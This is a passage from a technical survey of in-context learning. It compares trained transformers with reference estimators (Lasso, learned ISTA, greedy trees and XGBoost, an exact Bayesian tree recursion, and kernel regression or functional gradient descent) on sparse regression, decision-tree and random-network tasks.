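Several papers prove that some setting of a transformer's weights makes it run a Lasso-like algorithm. Bai and colleagues build theirs from the proximal gradient steps above. Every position in the prompt stores its example together with the current estimate of w. An attention layer computes the residual w·xᵢ − yᵢ for each example, multiplies it by xᵢ and averages the results, which gives the gradient. Their attention uses the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) in place of the softmax, so two heads can handle the positive and negative residuals. The feed-forward network then applies the soft threshold, which needs only two ReLUs per weight:

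ReLU(u − t) − ReLU(−u − t)

For inputs with bounded size, their theorem guarantees an estimate whose Lasso objective is within ε of the minimum, using

βB²/ε + 1

layers, rounded up. Here β bounds the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/k, and B is at least twice the length of the Lasso's weight vector. On Garg and colleagues' task with 10 examples, β is around 5, and B = 4 covers weight vectors of length up to 2. An objective gap of 0.01 then takes about 8,000 layers. The trained transformer had 12. The theorem gives a sufficient number of layers, not the fewest possible, but it does not explain how a 12-layer network could match the Lasso.

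A small gap in the objective does not guarantee similar predictions either. In the earlier example with α = 0.01, the objective after 12 steps is only 0.006 above its minimum, but the mean squared difference from the Lasso's predictions over standard normal queries is 1.24, nearly a third of the outputs' variance. When there are fewer examples than input dimensions, very different weight vectors can fit the examples almost equally well, and a weak penalty adds little difference between their objectives. For ridge regression, Bai and colleagues bound the difference in predictions directly, and the number of layers grows only with log(1/ε).

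They have a stronger result for sparse tasks with noise. Given a number of examples of at least the order of s log d, where s is the number of non-zero weights and d the number of inputs, a transformer can reach an expected squared error of

σ²[1 + O(s log d / k)]

with high probability. Up to logarithmic factors, no method does better in general. The number of layers in this result grows as 1/σ², however, so it does not cover the noiseless task. The bound also concerns errors, and many predictors other than the Lasso would satisfy it.

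Bai and colleagues also prove that transformers with the lowest possible loss on a finite training set have a small error on new sparse tasks if the set is large enough. This brings the theory closer to how transformers are trained, but gradient descent might not find the lowest loss, and a network could reach a low loss without running the Lasso.

*Transformers with Signatures* (2026) studies tasks that are functions of whole paths, and applies the Lasso to features called signatures, which are repeated integrals along a path. Its proof writes the transformer's error as the sum of three differences: between the transformer and the Lasso, between the Lasso and the best sparse combination of features, and between that combination and the true function. The last difference is zero for a linear task. The proof constructs the transformer in a way that controls the first difference, but for a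 trained network that difference would have to be measured.

### A faster algorithm than the Lasso's

Plain ISTA converges slowly, which suggests that a 12-layer transformer might use a faster method. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*. They started from learned ISTA (LISTA), a family of methods that keep the form of the ISTA step but learn some of its matrices and thresholds from many sample problems. Older versions of LISTA work only when every problem has the same input matrix X, but X changes from prompt to prompt.

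Their variant, LISTA-VM (for "varying measurements"), replaces the fixed step size with a learned matrix M and uses a learned threshold θ, both of which can differ from layer to layer:

u = w − 1/(2n+1) · M Xᵀ(Xw − y)

followed by a soft threshold at θ. Here n is the number of examples. Since the step uses the current prompt's X, the same M and θ work for every prompt. Liu and colleagues construct a transformer with four ReLU attention heads per layer that carries out one such step in each layer.

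They prove that, with enough examples, the distance to the true weights shrinks by a constant factor with every layer. Plain ISTA has no such guarantee in general. But for 3 active inputs out of 20 and a 10% chance of failure, the formula requires about 5,100/c examples, where c is an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore does not cover prompts of 10 examples unless c is in the hundreds.

ISTA converges to the minimum of the Lasso objective, where the penalty has made the weights too small, whereas LISTA-VM converges to the true weights under the conditions of the theorem. A transformer that ran LISTA-VM could therefore resemble a Lasso solver internally and still make measurably different predictions from the Lasso on the same prompts.

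Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on Garg and colleagues' noiseless task with 10 examples. A 12-layer GPT-2-type model had the lowest error, followed by a smaller transformer built to resemble the construction. LISTA-VM with 12 steps came third, ahead of ISTA and its accelerated version, FISTA, each with 12 steps. The older LISTA methods did worst, but they roughly matched the smaller transformer when X was the same in training and testing.

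The transformers beat a Lasso solver stopped after 12 steps, when its estimate may still be far from the Lasso solution. The results also count against the simplest reading of the theory, because the GPT-2 model and the trained LISTA-VM had different errors and so cannot have made the same predictions. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since Liu and colleagues trained LISTA-VM to recover the weights and the transformers to predict outputs.

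In another test, the three active inputs always came from the first 10 coordinates, in both training and testing. Both transformers improved greatly, while the standard methods hardly changed. When Liu and colleagues built this restriction into LISTA-VM, its error fell almost tenfold, to about 0.07, comparable with that of the smaller transformer. The ordinary Lasso treats all 20 coordinates alike, so a fair comparison with models that use this restriction would limit the Lasso to the same 10 coordinates.

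### What researchers have found inside trained models

In *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024) examined the computation in transformers trained on noisy regression tasks with 16 inputs and 4 non-zero weights. To measure how much a head matters, they set its output to zero and recorded the increase in error. No head stood out in the first layer, but in each later layer one head mattered much more than the others.

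The researchers then kept the whole first layer but only the most important head in each later layer, and trained the pruned model a little further. It performed almost as well as the original at every layer. A transformer with a single head in all its layers did worse. The first layer seems to do something that needs several heads, while the later layers do something simpler.

Chen and colleagues propose that the first layer estimates how strongly each input coordinate is correlated with the output,

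r̂ⱼ = (1/k) Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ

and multiplies the coordinate by this number. The later layers then run ordinary gradient descent on the rescaled inputs. Coordinates that matter tend to have larger correlations, so gradient descent learns their weights faster. There is no soft threshold, and no weight needs to become exactly zero.

On the earlier two-example prompt, the correlations are (2, 1, 1). Gradient descent on the rescaled inputs, starting from zero, converges to weights of (1.78, 0.22, 0.22) in the original coordinates. These lie between the least-squares weights, (1.33, 0.67, 0.67), and the Lasso weights with α = 0.01, (1.99, 0, 0). For the query (0, 1, 1), gradient descent on the rescaled inputs predicts 0.44, least squares predicts 1.33 and the Lasso predicts 0, so comparing predictions on suitable prompts could distinguish the three methods.

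Chen and colleagues prove that their method can match the Lasso's known error rate, up to logarithmic factors, when there are at least as many examples as inputs. With fewer examples, their guarantee is worse than the Lasso's. Garg and colleagues' results for 5 and 10 examples fall in that range, so the theory does not explain why the transformer nearly matches the Lasso there.

To look for the rescaling in trained models, Chen and colleagues took the first layer's output vectors at positions without an answer, paired them with the answers, and ran gradient descent. The error was lower for models with four or eight heads than for those with one. This supports the idea that a first layer with several heads prepares the data for later steps. It does not establish that the layer multiplies inputs by their correlations, because other kinds of preparation could also help gradient descent.

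The constructions also differ in where sparsity enters. Bai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues put a soft threshold in every feed-forward network, whereas Chen and colleagues' theory omits these networks and uses only a simplified attention. One way to test where sparsity enters in a trained model would be to disable its feed-forward networks layer by layer. So far, the experiments show that different layers perform different functions, but not that the model implements a Lasso solver.

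### A larger test with plentiful data

In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) compared a transformer with the Lasso on a larger problem, with 100 inputs and a noise variance of 1. "Amortised" means the computationally intensive training happens once, after which each new dataset needs only a single pass through the network. They trained the model on 5,400 tasks and tested it on 600 others, with the share of zero weights varying from task to task. The model outputs a weight for each input by multiplying an estimated size by a number between 0 and 1, which can switch the weight off.

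Each method's score was the cosine similarity between its estimated weights and the true ones, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The Lasso scored close to 1 at every level of sparsity. The transformer did worse early in training, especially on the sparsest tasks, but came close to the Lasso after 500 passes through the training tasks.

This is weaker evidence of a match than it may seem, because each task had 400 to 500 observations, at least four for every weight, and many methods would do well with that much data. With only five active inputs and weights of variance 1, plain least squares would have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 at 400 observations, and higher still with more active inputs. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the weights, so it cannot detect the shrinkage that distinguishes the Lasso from an unpenalised fit.

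Another measurement by Shreshtth and colleagues points to a real difference between the transformer and the Lasso. They fixed the true weights, generated 30 datasets from them, and recorded how much the transformer's estimates varied. With 500 observations and 95 of the 100 weights equal to zero, the average standard deviation of an estimated weight was 0.085. Least squares, which doesn't use sparsity, would have a standard deviation of 0.05.

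## Decision trees against greedy learning and boosting

The published errors don't show how closely a transformer's predictions match the Lasso's on sparse regression, but they do show a mismatch with standard learners on decision trees. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained has a much lower error than the two standard tree learners they tried, so it must make different predictions. The mismatch is harder to interpret because the transformer had also learned facts about the task that the tree learners lacked.

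### The task

Each function is a full binary tree of depth 4, with 15 splits and 16 leaves. Each split tests the sign of one of the 20 input coordinates, picked uniformly at random, and each leaf holds a value drawn from a standard normal distribution. The inputs are also standard normal, and the outputs contain no noise. A coordinate can occur twice on the same path, which makes some leaves unreachable. A predictor that always outputs zero has an expected squared error of 1.

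Garg and colleagues used the same 12-layer model as for linear functions. They began training with 26 examples per prompt and 5 active coordinates, and gradually increased these to 101 examples and all 20 coordinates.

### Greedy trees and boosting

Finding the best tree for a dataset is NP-hard, as Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning a Decision Tree Algorithm with Transformers*, so the usual methods choose one split at a time. Greedy tree learning starts with all the examples in one group. It tries every coordinate and threshold and keeps the split that gives the lowest variance of outputs within the two parts, weighted by their sizes. It then splits each part the same way until the tree reaches a maximum depth. Each leaf predicts the average output of its examples.

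The method is called greedy because it judges a split only by its immediate effect, which can be misleading. Here are four examples with three coordinates, of which only the signs matter:

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | 1.2 |
| B | − | − | + | 0.8 |
| C | + | − | + | −1.1 |
| D | − | + | − | −0.9 |

Suppose the true tree splits on x₁ and then on x₂ on both sides, so x₃ has no effect. The variance of the outputs is 1.025. Splitting on x₁ lowers it by 0.0025, on x₂ by 0.0225 and on x₃ by 0.27. The greedy method therefore starts with the irrelevant x₃, and a tree of depth 2 then cannot separate A, B and C. For the query (−, −, −) it predicts −0.9, the output of D, instead of the correct 0.8.

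The same thing can easily happen in Garg and colleagues' task. If no coordinate repeats along a path, each side of the true first split averages eight independent leaf values. On average, knowing that split reduces the variance by 1/16, out of a total of 15/16, but in half of all trees it removes less than about 3% of the total. A random tree leaves about nine of the 20 coordinates unused. With 100 examples, the unused coordinate that appears to remove the most variance typically also removes about 3%, by chance. The method has even more chances to go wrong if it must also choose thresholds, since 100 examples allow 99 different cuts on each coordinate.

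A wrong first split makes the true tree harder to learn because the algorithm then has to find the true split separately in both branches, with fewer examples in each and one less level of depth.

Boosting builds many trees instead of one. *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) describes the general procedure, in which each new learner predicts the residual error of the current ensemble. The algorithm starts from a constant prediction, subtracts it from the outputs, fits a small tree to what remains, and adds a fraction of that tree's predictions to the current prediction. It then repeats this with the new residuals. XGBoost, a widely used implementation, also grows its trees greedily, but a later tree can use a coordinate that earlier ones missed.

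### A demonstrated mismatch

With 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12. Garg and colleagues ran both tree learners on the original inputs and on their signs alone. The last column gives the smallest squared difference from the transformer's predictions that the triangle bound allows.

| Reference estimator | Error | Smallest possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree | 0.80 | 0.30 |
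| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Greedy tree, signs only | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| XGBoost, signs only | 0.31 | 0.04 |

The transformer matches none of the four. Even the smallest of these differences, 0.04, is a third of the transformer's squared error. The true difference could be much larger, up to 0.82 for XGBoost with signs under the same bound.

On the original inputs, the tree learners recover little of the structure. If no coordinate repeats along a path, the best additive model of the coordinates' signs would have an error of about 0.69. XGBoost's error of 0.62 is only slightly lower, although its trees can represent interactions between coordinates.

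### What the transformer knew in advance

The transformer trained on 32 million random trees, from which it could learn that every tree has four levels, every threshold is zero, all coordinates are equally likely and the leaf values are standard normal. The tree learners had only the 100 examples in the prompt.

Garg and colleagues tuned both methods, choosing the settings that gave the lowest error at 100 examples. The greedy tree had a depth of 2 on the original inputs and 4 on their signs. XGBoost used 50 trees of depth 4 with a learning rate of 0.1 in both cases. The greedy tree did better on the original inputs with half the true depth, presumably because deeper splits mostly fitted chance patterns.

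Replacing the inputs with their signs gives XGBoost one more fact about the task, that the thresholds are zero, and halves its error. A large part of the original gap therefore comes from XGBoost lacking this information, and is weak evidence of how well either method learns from examples.

How much information about the task a baseline should be given depends on the question. Running XGBoost on the original inputs tests whether the transformer behaves like an off-the-shelf tree learner, and it clearly doesn't. Running XGBoost on the signs of the inputs tests whether the transformer behaves like a tree learner that is given the thresholds. Measuring how well the transformer uses its examples requires a comparison with the Bayes-optimal predictor, which uses the full task distribution.

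### An exact reference

There are 20¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, ways to assign coordinates to the 15 splits, so listing every tree is infeasible. The average over trees can still be computed exactly because the two subtrees below a split are independent. The recursion below is an original derivation for this task, though statisticians have published similar ones.

Let R be a cell, meaning the set of inputs that satisfy some sign conditions such as x₃ > 0 and x₇ < 0. Let E_h(R) be the evidence from the examples in R: the probability density of their outputs, averaged over all random trees with h levels of splits. Then

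E_h(R) = (1/20) Σⱼ E_{h−1}(R, xⱼ < 0) · E_{h−1}(R, xⱼ > 0)

where j runs over the 20 coordinates. A cell without examples has evidence 1. At h = 0 the cell is a leaf, and E₀(R) is the density of its outputs under a normal distribution with mean zero, variances 1 + σ² and covariances 1.

Here σ² is the variance of a little noise added to the outputs. Without noise, all outputs from one leaf are equal, and the density is either zero or infinite. Ideally, the experimenter trains and tests the transformer with the same noise, so that the reference is exactly optimal for the transformer's task.

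To predict the answer for a query x, a second recursion follows the cells that contain x:

N_h(R) = (1/20) Σⱼ N_{h−1}(the half of R with x) · E_{h−1}(the other half)

It starts from N₀(R) = E₀(R) · S/(n + σ²), where S is the sum of the n outputs in the leaf. The prediction is N₄(R)/E₄(R), with R set to the whole input space.

With 40 possible sign conditions at each of four levels, there are at most 40⁴, or 2.56 million, sequences of conditions. Order and repetition don't matter, so there are 87,440 different leaf cells, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

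The example with four data points has 27 possible trees of depth 2. As the noise goes to zero, only four of them fit, all equally probable, and none starts with x₃. For the query (−, −, −), three of the four predict 0.8 and one predicts −0.9, so the posterior mean is 0.375, which no single fitting tree would predict. This is closer to the true value of 0.8 than the greedy tree's prediction of −0.9.

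Similar recursions already exist for other problems. *Optional Pólya Tree and Bayesian Inference* (Wong and Ma, 2010) derives one for estimating probability densities, with randomly chosen split coordinates. *Bayesian Decision Trees via Tractable Priors and Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (Sullivan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) derives one for classification trees with arbitrary thresholds. Its algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of examples, but the exponent grows with the number of features. Fixed thresholds and a known depth make Garg and colleagues' task much easier.

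Sullivan and colleagues also replace the sum with a maximum, which gives the single most probable tree. The same change to the recursion above would provide a second reference. Short prompts could then show whether a transformer's predictions are closer to an average over trees or to the output of the most probable tree.

For larger problems, sampling may be the only option. In *Prediction Algorithms Achieving Bayesian Decision Theoretical Optimality Based on Decision Trees*, Nakahara, Saito and colleagues (2023) use the same uniform prior over split coordinates. They consider the full sum over assignments infeasible in general, so they approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly from one assignment to another. Sullivan and colleagues warn that such samplers can get stuck among similar trees and miss other probable ones. An experimenter who used a stuck sampler as the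 reference could mistake its error for the transformer's.

A literature search found no study that compared a transformer with the exact posterior for this task. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) tests another type of sequence model on the same trees and again uses a greedy tree of depth 2 and XGBoost with 50 trees as baselines.

### How far from optimal?

A rough calculation, without running the recursion, suggests that the transformer is well short of the optimum at 100 examples. Leaf values are continuous, so two examples with exactly equal outputs must come from the same leaf. The examples can therefore be grouped by leaf, and the only uncertainty is which coordinates separate the groups.

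If the three levels above one of the eight lowest splits are known and n examples reach that split, a given wrong coordinate sorts them into the same two groups as the true one with probability 2^(1−n). Averaging over the distribution of n, which has a mean of 12.5, and over the possible wrong coordinates gives about 0.05 such coordinates per split. Each adds at most 0.25 to the expected squared error, because it disagrees with the true coordinate on half of the queries, where a prediction halfway between the two leaf values has an expected squared error of 0.5. Together they add at most about 0.013. Each leaf also has a 0.0016 probability of receiving no examples, which adds slightly more error.

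The higher splits each sort 25 or more examples on average, so they are rarely ambiguous. The Bayes-optimal error should therefore be below about 0.02, and the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and the optimal ones should be about 0.1. Running the recursion would give the exact figure.

If this estimate is right, the transformer's advantage over XGBoost doesn't mean it performs near-optimal inference. The result was similar for sparse regression, where the transformer was far behind an exhaustive search on short prompts. Garg and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering their tree-trained transformer might yield new algorithms that learn from fewer examples. The recursion is already such an algorithm for this family, and no other algorithm can have a lower expected error.

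### Later transformers trained on trees

Two later projects used trees in training but tested on real datasets. Neither measured the difference between a transformer's predictions and those of an exact posterior.

MetaTree, by Zhuang and colleagues, outputs a decision tree instead of a prediction. It takes a table of up to 256 examples with 10 features and picks one entry, whose column and value give the feature and threshold for a split. It then repeats this on each of the two resulting subsets. For training, Zhuang and colleagues fitted 10.8 million trees of depth 2 to samples from several hundred classification datasets. Half came from CART, a greedy method, and half from GOSDT, which optimises the whole tree at once. They trained MetaTree first to imitate the GOSDT trees, and then to imitate whichever of the CART and GOSDT trees was more accurate on held-out data.

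MetaTree had the highest accuracy of five methods on 72 of 91 new datasets, with an average rank of 1.34 at depth 2, compared with 2.68 for GOSDT and 3.30 for CART. CART failed on noisy versions of a problem like the four-example one above, where the first split looks useless until the second is in place, but MetaTree learned to solve them.

Zhuang and colleagues compared the methods' splits by correlating the labels that each split assigns to the same data. They left out samples on which CART and GOSDT nearly agreed. MetaTree's splits tended to resemble those of whichever of the two generalised better, with a correlation of 0.64 between the difference in resemblance and the difference in accuracy. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to make non-greedy splits. But MetaTree was trained to copy optimised trees, whereas Garg and colleagues' transformer was trained only on inputs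 and outputs, so the result doesn't show that their transformer chooses splits in a similar way.

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learning Transformers Are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers* (den Breejen, Bae and colleagues, 2024) introduces TabForestPFN, which predicts class labels directly, as Garg and colleagues' model predicts numbers. It builds on TabPFN, an earlier transformer trained on synthetic datasets. *Position* (2025) calls such models prior-data fitted networks. Den Breejen and colleagues added a second source of synthetic data. They fit a decision tree, with a depth between 1 and 25, to 1,024 random points with random targets, then used that tree to label new points.

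On 94 datasets from the TabZilla benchmark, TabForestPFN had a mean rank of 9.7 among 28 methods (lower is better) without any change to its weights, about the same as XGBoost's 9.8. A version pretrained only on the tree data ranked much worse, at 15.7, so learning to predict random trees did not by itself produce a good general-purpose classifier. Fine-tuning the weights on each new dataset improved the mean rank to 8.4 for TabForestPFN and 10.9 for the tree-only version.

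Den Breejen and colleagues also looked at two datasets on which tree methods beat ordinary neural networks by a wide margin. Fine-tuned versions of TabPFN and of the model pretrained only on trees were closer in accuracy to the tree methods than to the other networks. They attribute this to complex decision boundaries, which they measured on one dataset by how sharply predicted probabilities change between neighbouring points. The evidence is limited because they chose the datasets for their large gap and compared only accuracies, not individual predictions. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so these results do not show what the models learn from the prompt alone.

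## Small neural networks against gradient descent and kernel regression

For decision trees, the errors alone showed that the transformer does not predict like the standard learners. For small neural networks, its error equals that of the natural reference estimator to two decimal places, but their predictions could still differ, because a very different procedure should have almost the same error.

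### The task and its reference

Garg and colleagues generated random functions of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to 100

Each term is one hidden unit, which outputs zero unless its weighted sum wᵢ·x is positive (the ReLU function). The inputs and the 20 entries of each wᵢ are standard normal, and the output weights αᵢ are normal with variance 2/100. The outputs contain no noise. Training prompts grew to 101 examples.

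For each prompt, the reference estimator is a new network of the same shape, trained only on that prompt's examples. Garg and colleagues trained it with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They used 5,000 steps, batches of 10 examples and a learning rate of 0.005. For prompts with 100 examples, they also tried other learning rates, larger batches, 400 hidden units and plain stochastic gradient descent, but no combination did better.

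With 100 examples, the transformer and the Adam-trained network both had an error of 0.17, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Their errors were also similar at other prompt lengths.

Garg and colleagues then tested the same transformer on prompts built from linear functions, which they had not trained it on. Its errors were 0.34, 0.05 and 0.01 with 20, 50 and 100 examples, compared with 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003 for the network trained with Adam. The comparison slightly favours the network, because they raised its learning rate tenfold for linear data but did not change the transformer's weights.

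### A reference that disagrees with itself

The reference network has 2,100 weights, so many settings fit 100 examples perfectly, and each run of Adam may find a different one. The distance between runs is therefore an essential control.

Runs of gradient descent can differ greatly. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) studies random networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. In noiseless experiments, gradient descent from random starting weights seemed to sample from the networks that fit the data. Averaging the predictions from many starting points gave the Bayes-optimal error.

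Suppose each run is a random draw from the posterior. Then, given the examples, the run and the true function are independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance V, the Bayes-optimal error is V, but a single run has an error of 2V.

### Deriving a deterministic rival

Another reference estimator treats the task as Gaussian process regression, which avoids this problem because it involves no random training. It needs only the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs.

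Take two inputs x and x′ with an angle θ between them, and average over all random networks. The output weights are independent with mean zero, so products of different hidden units cancel. The 100 remaining terms are equal on average, which gives

K(x, x′) = E[f(x)f(x′)] = 100 · (2/100) · E[max(0, w·x) · max(0, w·x′)]

Only the part of w in the plane of x and x′ matters. Write this part as a vector of length R at an angle φ from x. The angle is uniformly distributed, and R² has mean 2. Both factors are positive when φ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, so the expectation is

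2|x||x′| · (1/2π) · ∫ cos φ · cos(φ − θ) dφ

over that range. Since cos φ · cos(φ − θ) = ½[cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)], the integral equals ½[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]. Multiplying by the remaining factor of 2 gives

K(x, x′) = (1/π) |x||x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

For inputs of equal length, the correlation is 1 when they point in the same direction, 1/π ≈ 0.32 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

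Let 𝐊 be the matrix of K between all pairs of examples, y their outputs, and k(x) the vector of K between the query and each example. Kernel regression then predicts

k(x)ᵀ 𝐊⁻¹ y

This predictor is the posterior mean if the function's values are jointly normal, which they approach as the number of hidden units grows, by the central limit theorem. With 100 units, the fourth moment of the output at a fixed input is only 5% above that of a normal distribution, although the joint distribution over many inputs could deviate more. Even when the values are not normal, no other predictor linear in the outputs y has a lower expected squared error, because the error of a linear predictor depends only on the covariance.

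The approximation also depends on the length of the prompt. For random network targets, *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) shows that kernel regression is Bayes-optimal when the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension d. It is far from optimal when the number grows as d². In one experiment in the d² case, with 30 input dimensions and 20 hidden units, kernel regression had about 1,000 times the error of an Adam-trained network. Garg and colleagues' prompts fall between the two cases, since they have d = 20 and 100 examples, which is 5d or d²/4. However, their target functions have many more hidden units, which makes the individual units harder to identify.

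### Why the errors cannot decide

A short calculation gives the error kernel regression should have on this task. Since max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2, every random network is the sum of a linear function and a function that takes the same value at x and −x. The linear part accounts for exactly half of the output variance, and a term proportional to the input's length |x| accounts for another 33%. Quadratic variation with direction, spread over 209 independent patterns, accounts for about 15%, and finer variation with direction accounts for the last 2%.

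These shares give the kernel's eigenvalues λᵢ, one for each independent pattern: 0.326 for the length term, 0.025 for each of 20 linear terms, 0.00074 for each quadratic pattern, and very small values for the rest. A standard approximation for the average error with n examples is n·c, where c solves

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) = n

For n = 100, c is 0.00154 and the error is 0.15. A related formula gives the error on linear functions. The table compares these calculated errors with those Garg and colleagues measured.

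| Predictor | Random networks, 100 examples | Linear, 20 examples | Linear, 50 examples | Linear, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Adam-trained network | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Kernel regression (calculated) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| Least squares | 0.6 (calculated) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kernel regression accounts for the transformer's errors about as well as the Adam-trained network does. It also explains why the transformer learns linear functions more slowly than least squares does. Half of the variance in this family of functions is non-linear, so a predictor suited to the family treats some of a linear function's variation as curvature.

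The transformer's error of 0.17 is too low for two simpler methods to explain its predictions. Any prediction that is linear in the query has an error of at least 0.5 on random networks, because it captures at most half of the variance. Regression on the inputs and their length would have an error of about 0.22, so the transformer must also learn some of the quadratic variation.

Based on their errors alone, the transformer's and the Adam-trained network's predictions could have a squared difference anywhere from 0 to 0.68. The upper limit is much lower if kernel regression is close to Bayes-optimal here. In that case, each model's excess error of about 0.02 is also its squared difference from kernel regression, so the squared difference between the two models is at most about 0.08. The Bayes-optimal error may be somewhat lower than kernel regression's, which would loosen these limits.

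By the same reasoning, the Adam-trained network's variance between runs, measured around its own average, is at most about 0.02, so the mean squared difference between two runs is at most about 0.04. These runs are therefore unlike random draws from the posterior, whose error would be about 0.31.

Kernel regression, least squares and a network trained by gradient descent probably make similar predictions on prompts of 100 examples, so the experimenter would have to resolve differences of a few hundredths. The predictions differ more on very short prompts. Suppose the prompt has one example with output y, and the query has the same length as the example's input but is at right angles to it. Kernel regression predicts 0.32y. A network trained by gradient descent from very small starting weights predicts about 0, because the units that respond to the example all turn towards its input and then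 give zero for the query. Least squares also predicts 0 here, but it predicts −y for a query in the opposite direction to the example's input, where the other two predict 0.

### Gradient descent on a hidden network

Researchers have theories of how a transformer could carry out either gradient descent or kernel regression. For gradient descent, Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer with 2L layers can take L approximate gradient steps on the weights of a two-layer network, under some conditions on the activation, the loss and the range of the weights.

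Bai and colleagues' guarantee for two-layer networks is weaker than their results for ridge regression and the Lasso. Those problems are convex, and when a convex loss is also smooth, the transformer's small errors at each step add up only in proportion to the number of steps. A two-layer network's loss is not convex, so two nearly equal sets of weights can move apart during training, and a small early error can lead to a different final network. Bai and colleagues still guarantee that each step approximately follows the gradient, but their bound on the distance from exact gradient descent is much weaker. A transformer could therefore train its hidden network successfully and still make different predictions from a network trained by exact gradient descent.

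The construction also fits poorly with the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained. Its 12 layers would allow six gradient steps, while the reference takes 5,000 Adam steps. In Bai and colleagues' construction for the Lasso, every position stores the current weights. Here that would require 2,100 numbers per position, but each position in the trained transformer holds only 256. The transformer might use a compressed or faster version, but the theorem does not cover one.

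### Gradient descent on the function itself

Functional gradient descent changes the predicted function directly, without representing it as a network with weights. It starts from f₀ = 0 and repeats

f_{ℓ+1}(x) = f_ℓ(x) + r_ℓ · Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_ℓ(xᵢ)) · K(x, xᵢ)

where r_ℓ is the step size. Each step takes the current error on every example and spreads it to other inputs in proportion to the kernel K.

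This sum closely resembles attention, with K(x, xᵢ) as the query's weight on example i and the example's remaining error as the value. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, prove that one attention layer can perform one step exactly if its attention function equals the kernel. All the example positions update their errors at the same time, so each position needs to store only one changing number.

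Suppose two example inputs of equal length are at right angles, with outputs 1 and 0, and a query is at right angles to both. With all lengths scaled to 1, K is 1 for an input with itself and 0.32 for any two of these three inputs. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent predicts 0.16 for the query after one step and 0.21 after two, and it converges to the kernel regression prediction of 0.24.

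Cheng and colleagues prove that this convergence is general: as layers are added, the transformer's prediction approaches the Bayes-optimal one if the functions come from a Gaussian process with the same kernel. The proof doesn't say how close 12 layers would come, and the attention in Garg and colleagues' model uses a softmax instead of the kernel derived above. Several heads could partly make up for this. Cheng and colleagues show that heads with different attention functions can together implement the sum of their kernels, and the kernel here is approximately

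|x||x′| (0.32 + 0.5 cos θ + 0.16 cos² θ)

The three terms account for 98% of the output variance.

Cheng and colleagues trained small transformers on functions from three Gaussian processes, using several attention functions. Excluding softmax, the attention function that matched the process generally gave the lowest error. On data from an exponential kernel, softmax did better than the matching exponential attention with three layers and at least six examples. With 14 examples, the gap became very small from six layers on. They conjecture that softmax attention needs fewer steps but uses its examples less efficiently.

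They also looked at the weights that training finds. They prove that, under certain restrictions on the weights, functional gradient descent is a stationary point of the training loss, where the gradient is zero. Training does not have to end at such a point, but in most of their experiments the learned matrices approached the predicted form, while a few levelled off some distance away. The theorem covers functions from random two-layer ReLU networks, because rotating all the inputs leaves the functions' covariance unchanged. But the experiments used only Gaussian processes, so the theory has not yet been tested directly on Garg and colleagues' task.

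Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained a single softmax attention layer to assign points on a sphere to one of five classes, from 100 labelled examples. They compared its predictions directly with those of one step of functional gradient descent, using a Gaussian kernel and a step size that depends on how close the examples are to the query. They chose the kernel's width and the overall step size to minimise the gradient-descent predictor's own loss, and did not fit them to the transformer.

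During training, the transformer's predictions became close to the reference's, and the two responded to small changes in the query in nearly the same way. Comparing these responses is useful because two functions can agree at the tested points and still have different slopes there. With a constant step size, the reference had almost the same accuracy as the transformer but a higher loss, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

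Dragutinović and colleagues also found that most trained models gave the highest attention to examples near the query and copied their labels, but some attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels.

In *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Li, Duan and Liang (2025) prove that one softmax attention layer, trained by gradient descent, learns to attend to the examples whose input matches the query, which resembles looking up an answer. Their proof assumes a limited set of input vectors, each of which occurs many times in the prompt. In Garg and colleagues' task an exact match essentially never occurs, so this mechanism alone cannot explain the transformer's performance there.

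### Fixed kernels and learned features

The gradient-descent and kernel-regression accounts also overlap. If gradient descent changes only the output weights of a very wide network, starting from weights drawn from the task distribution, its predictions averaged over starting points are exactly those of kernel regression. The two methods differ substantially when gradient descent also changes the hidden weights, so that the units align with the directions that matter for the current function. This process, called feature learning, should need fewer examples when the function depends on only a few directions.

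Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, calculated the size of this saving for functions with a single hidden direction. The output is σ(a·x/√d), where the direction a changes from prompt to prompt and the curve σ stays the same. They split σ into parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, like the terms of a polynomial, and compared two one-layer attention models. The kernel learner applies a fixed non-linear transformation to every input, then linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. The feature learner applies linear attention to the original inputs, then passes the result through a curve learned in training.

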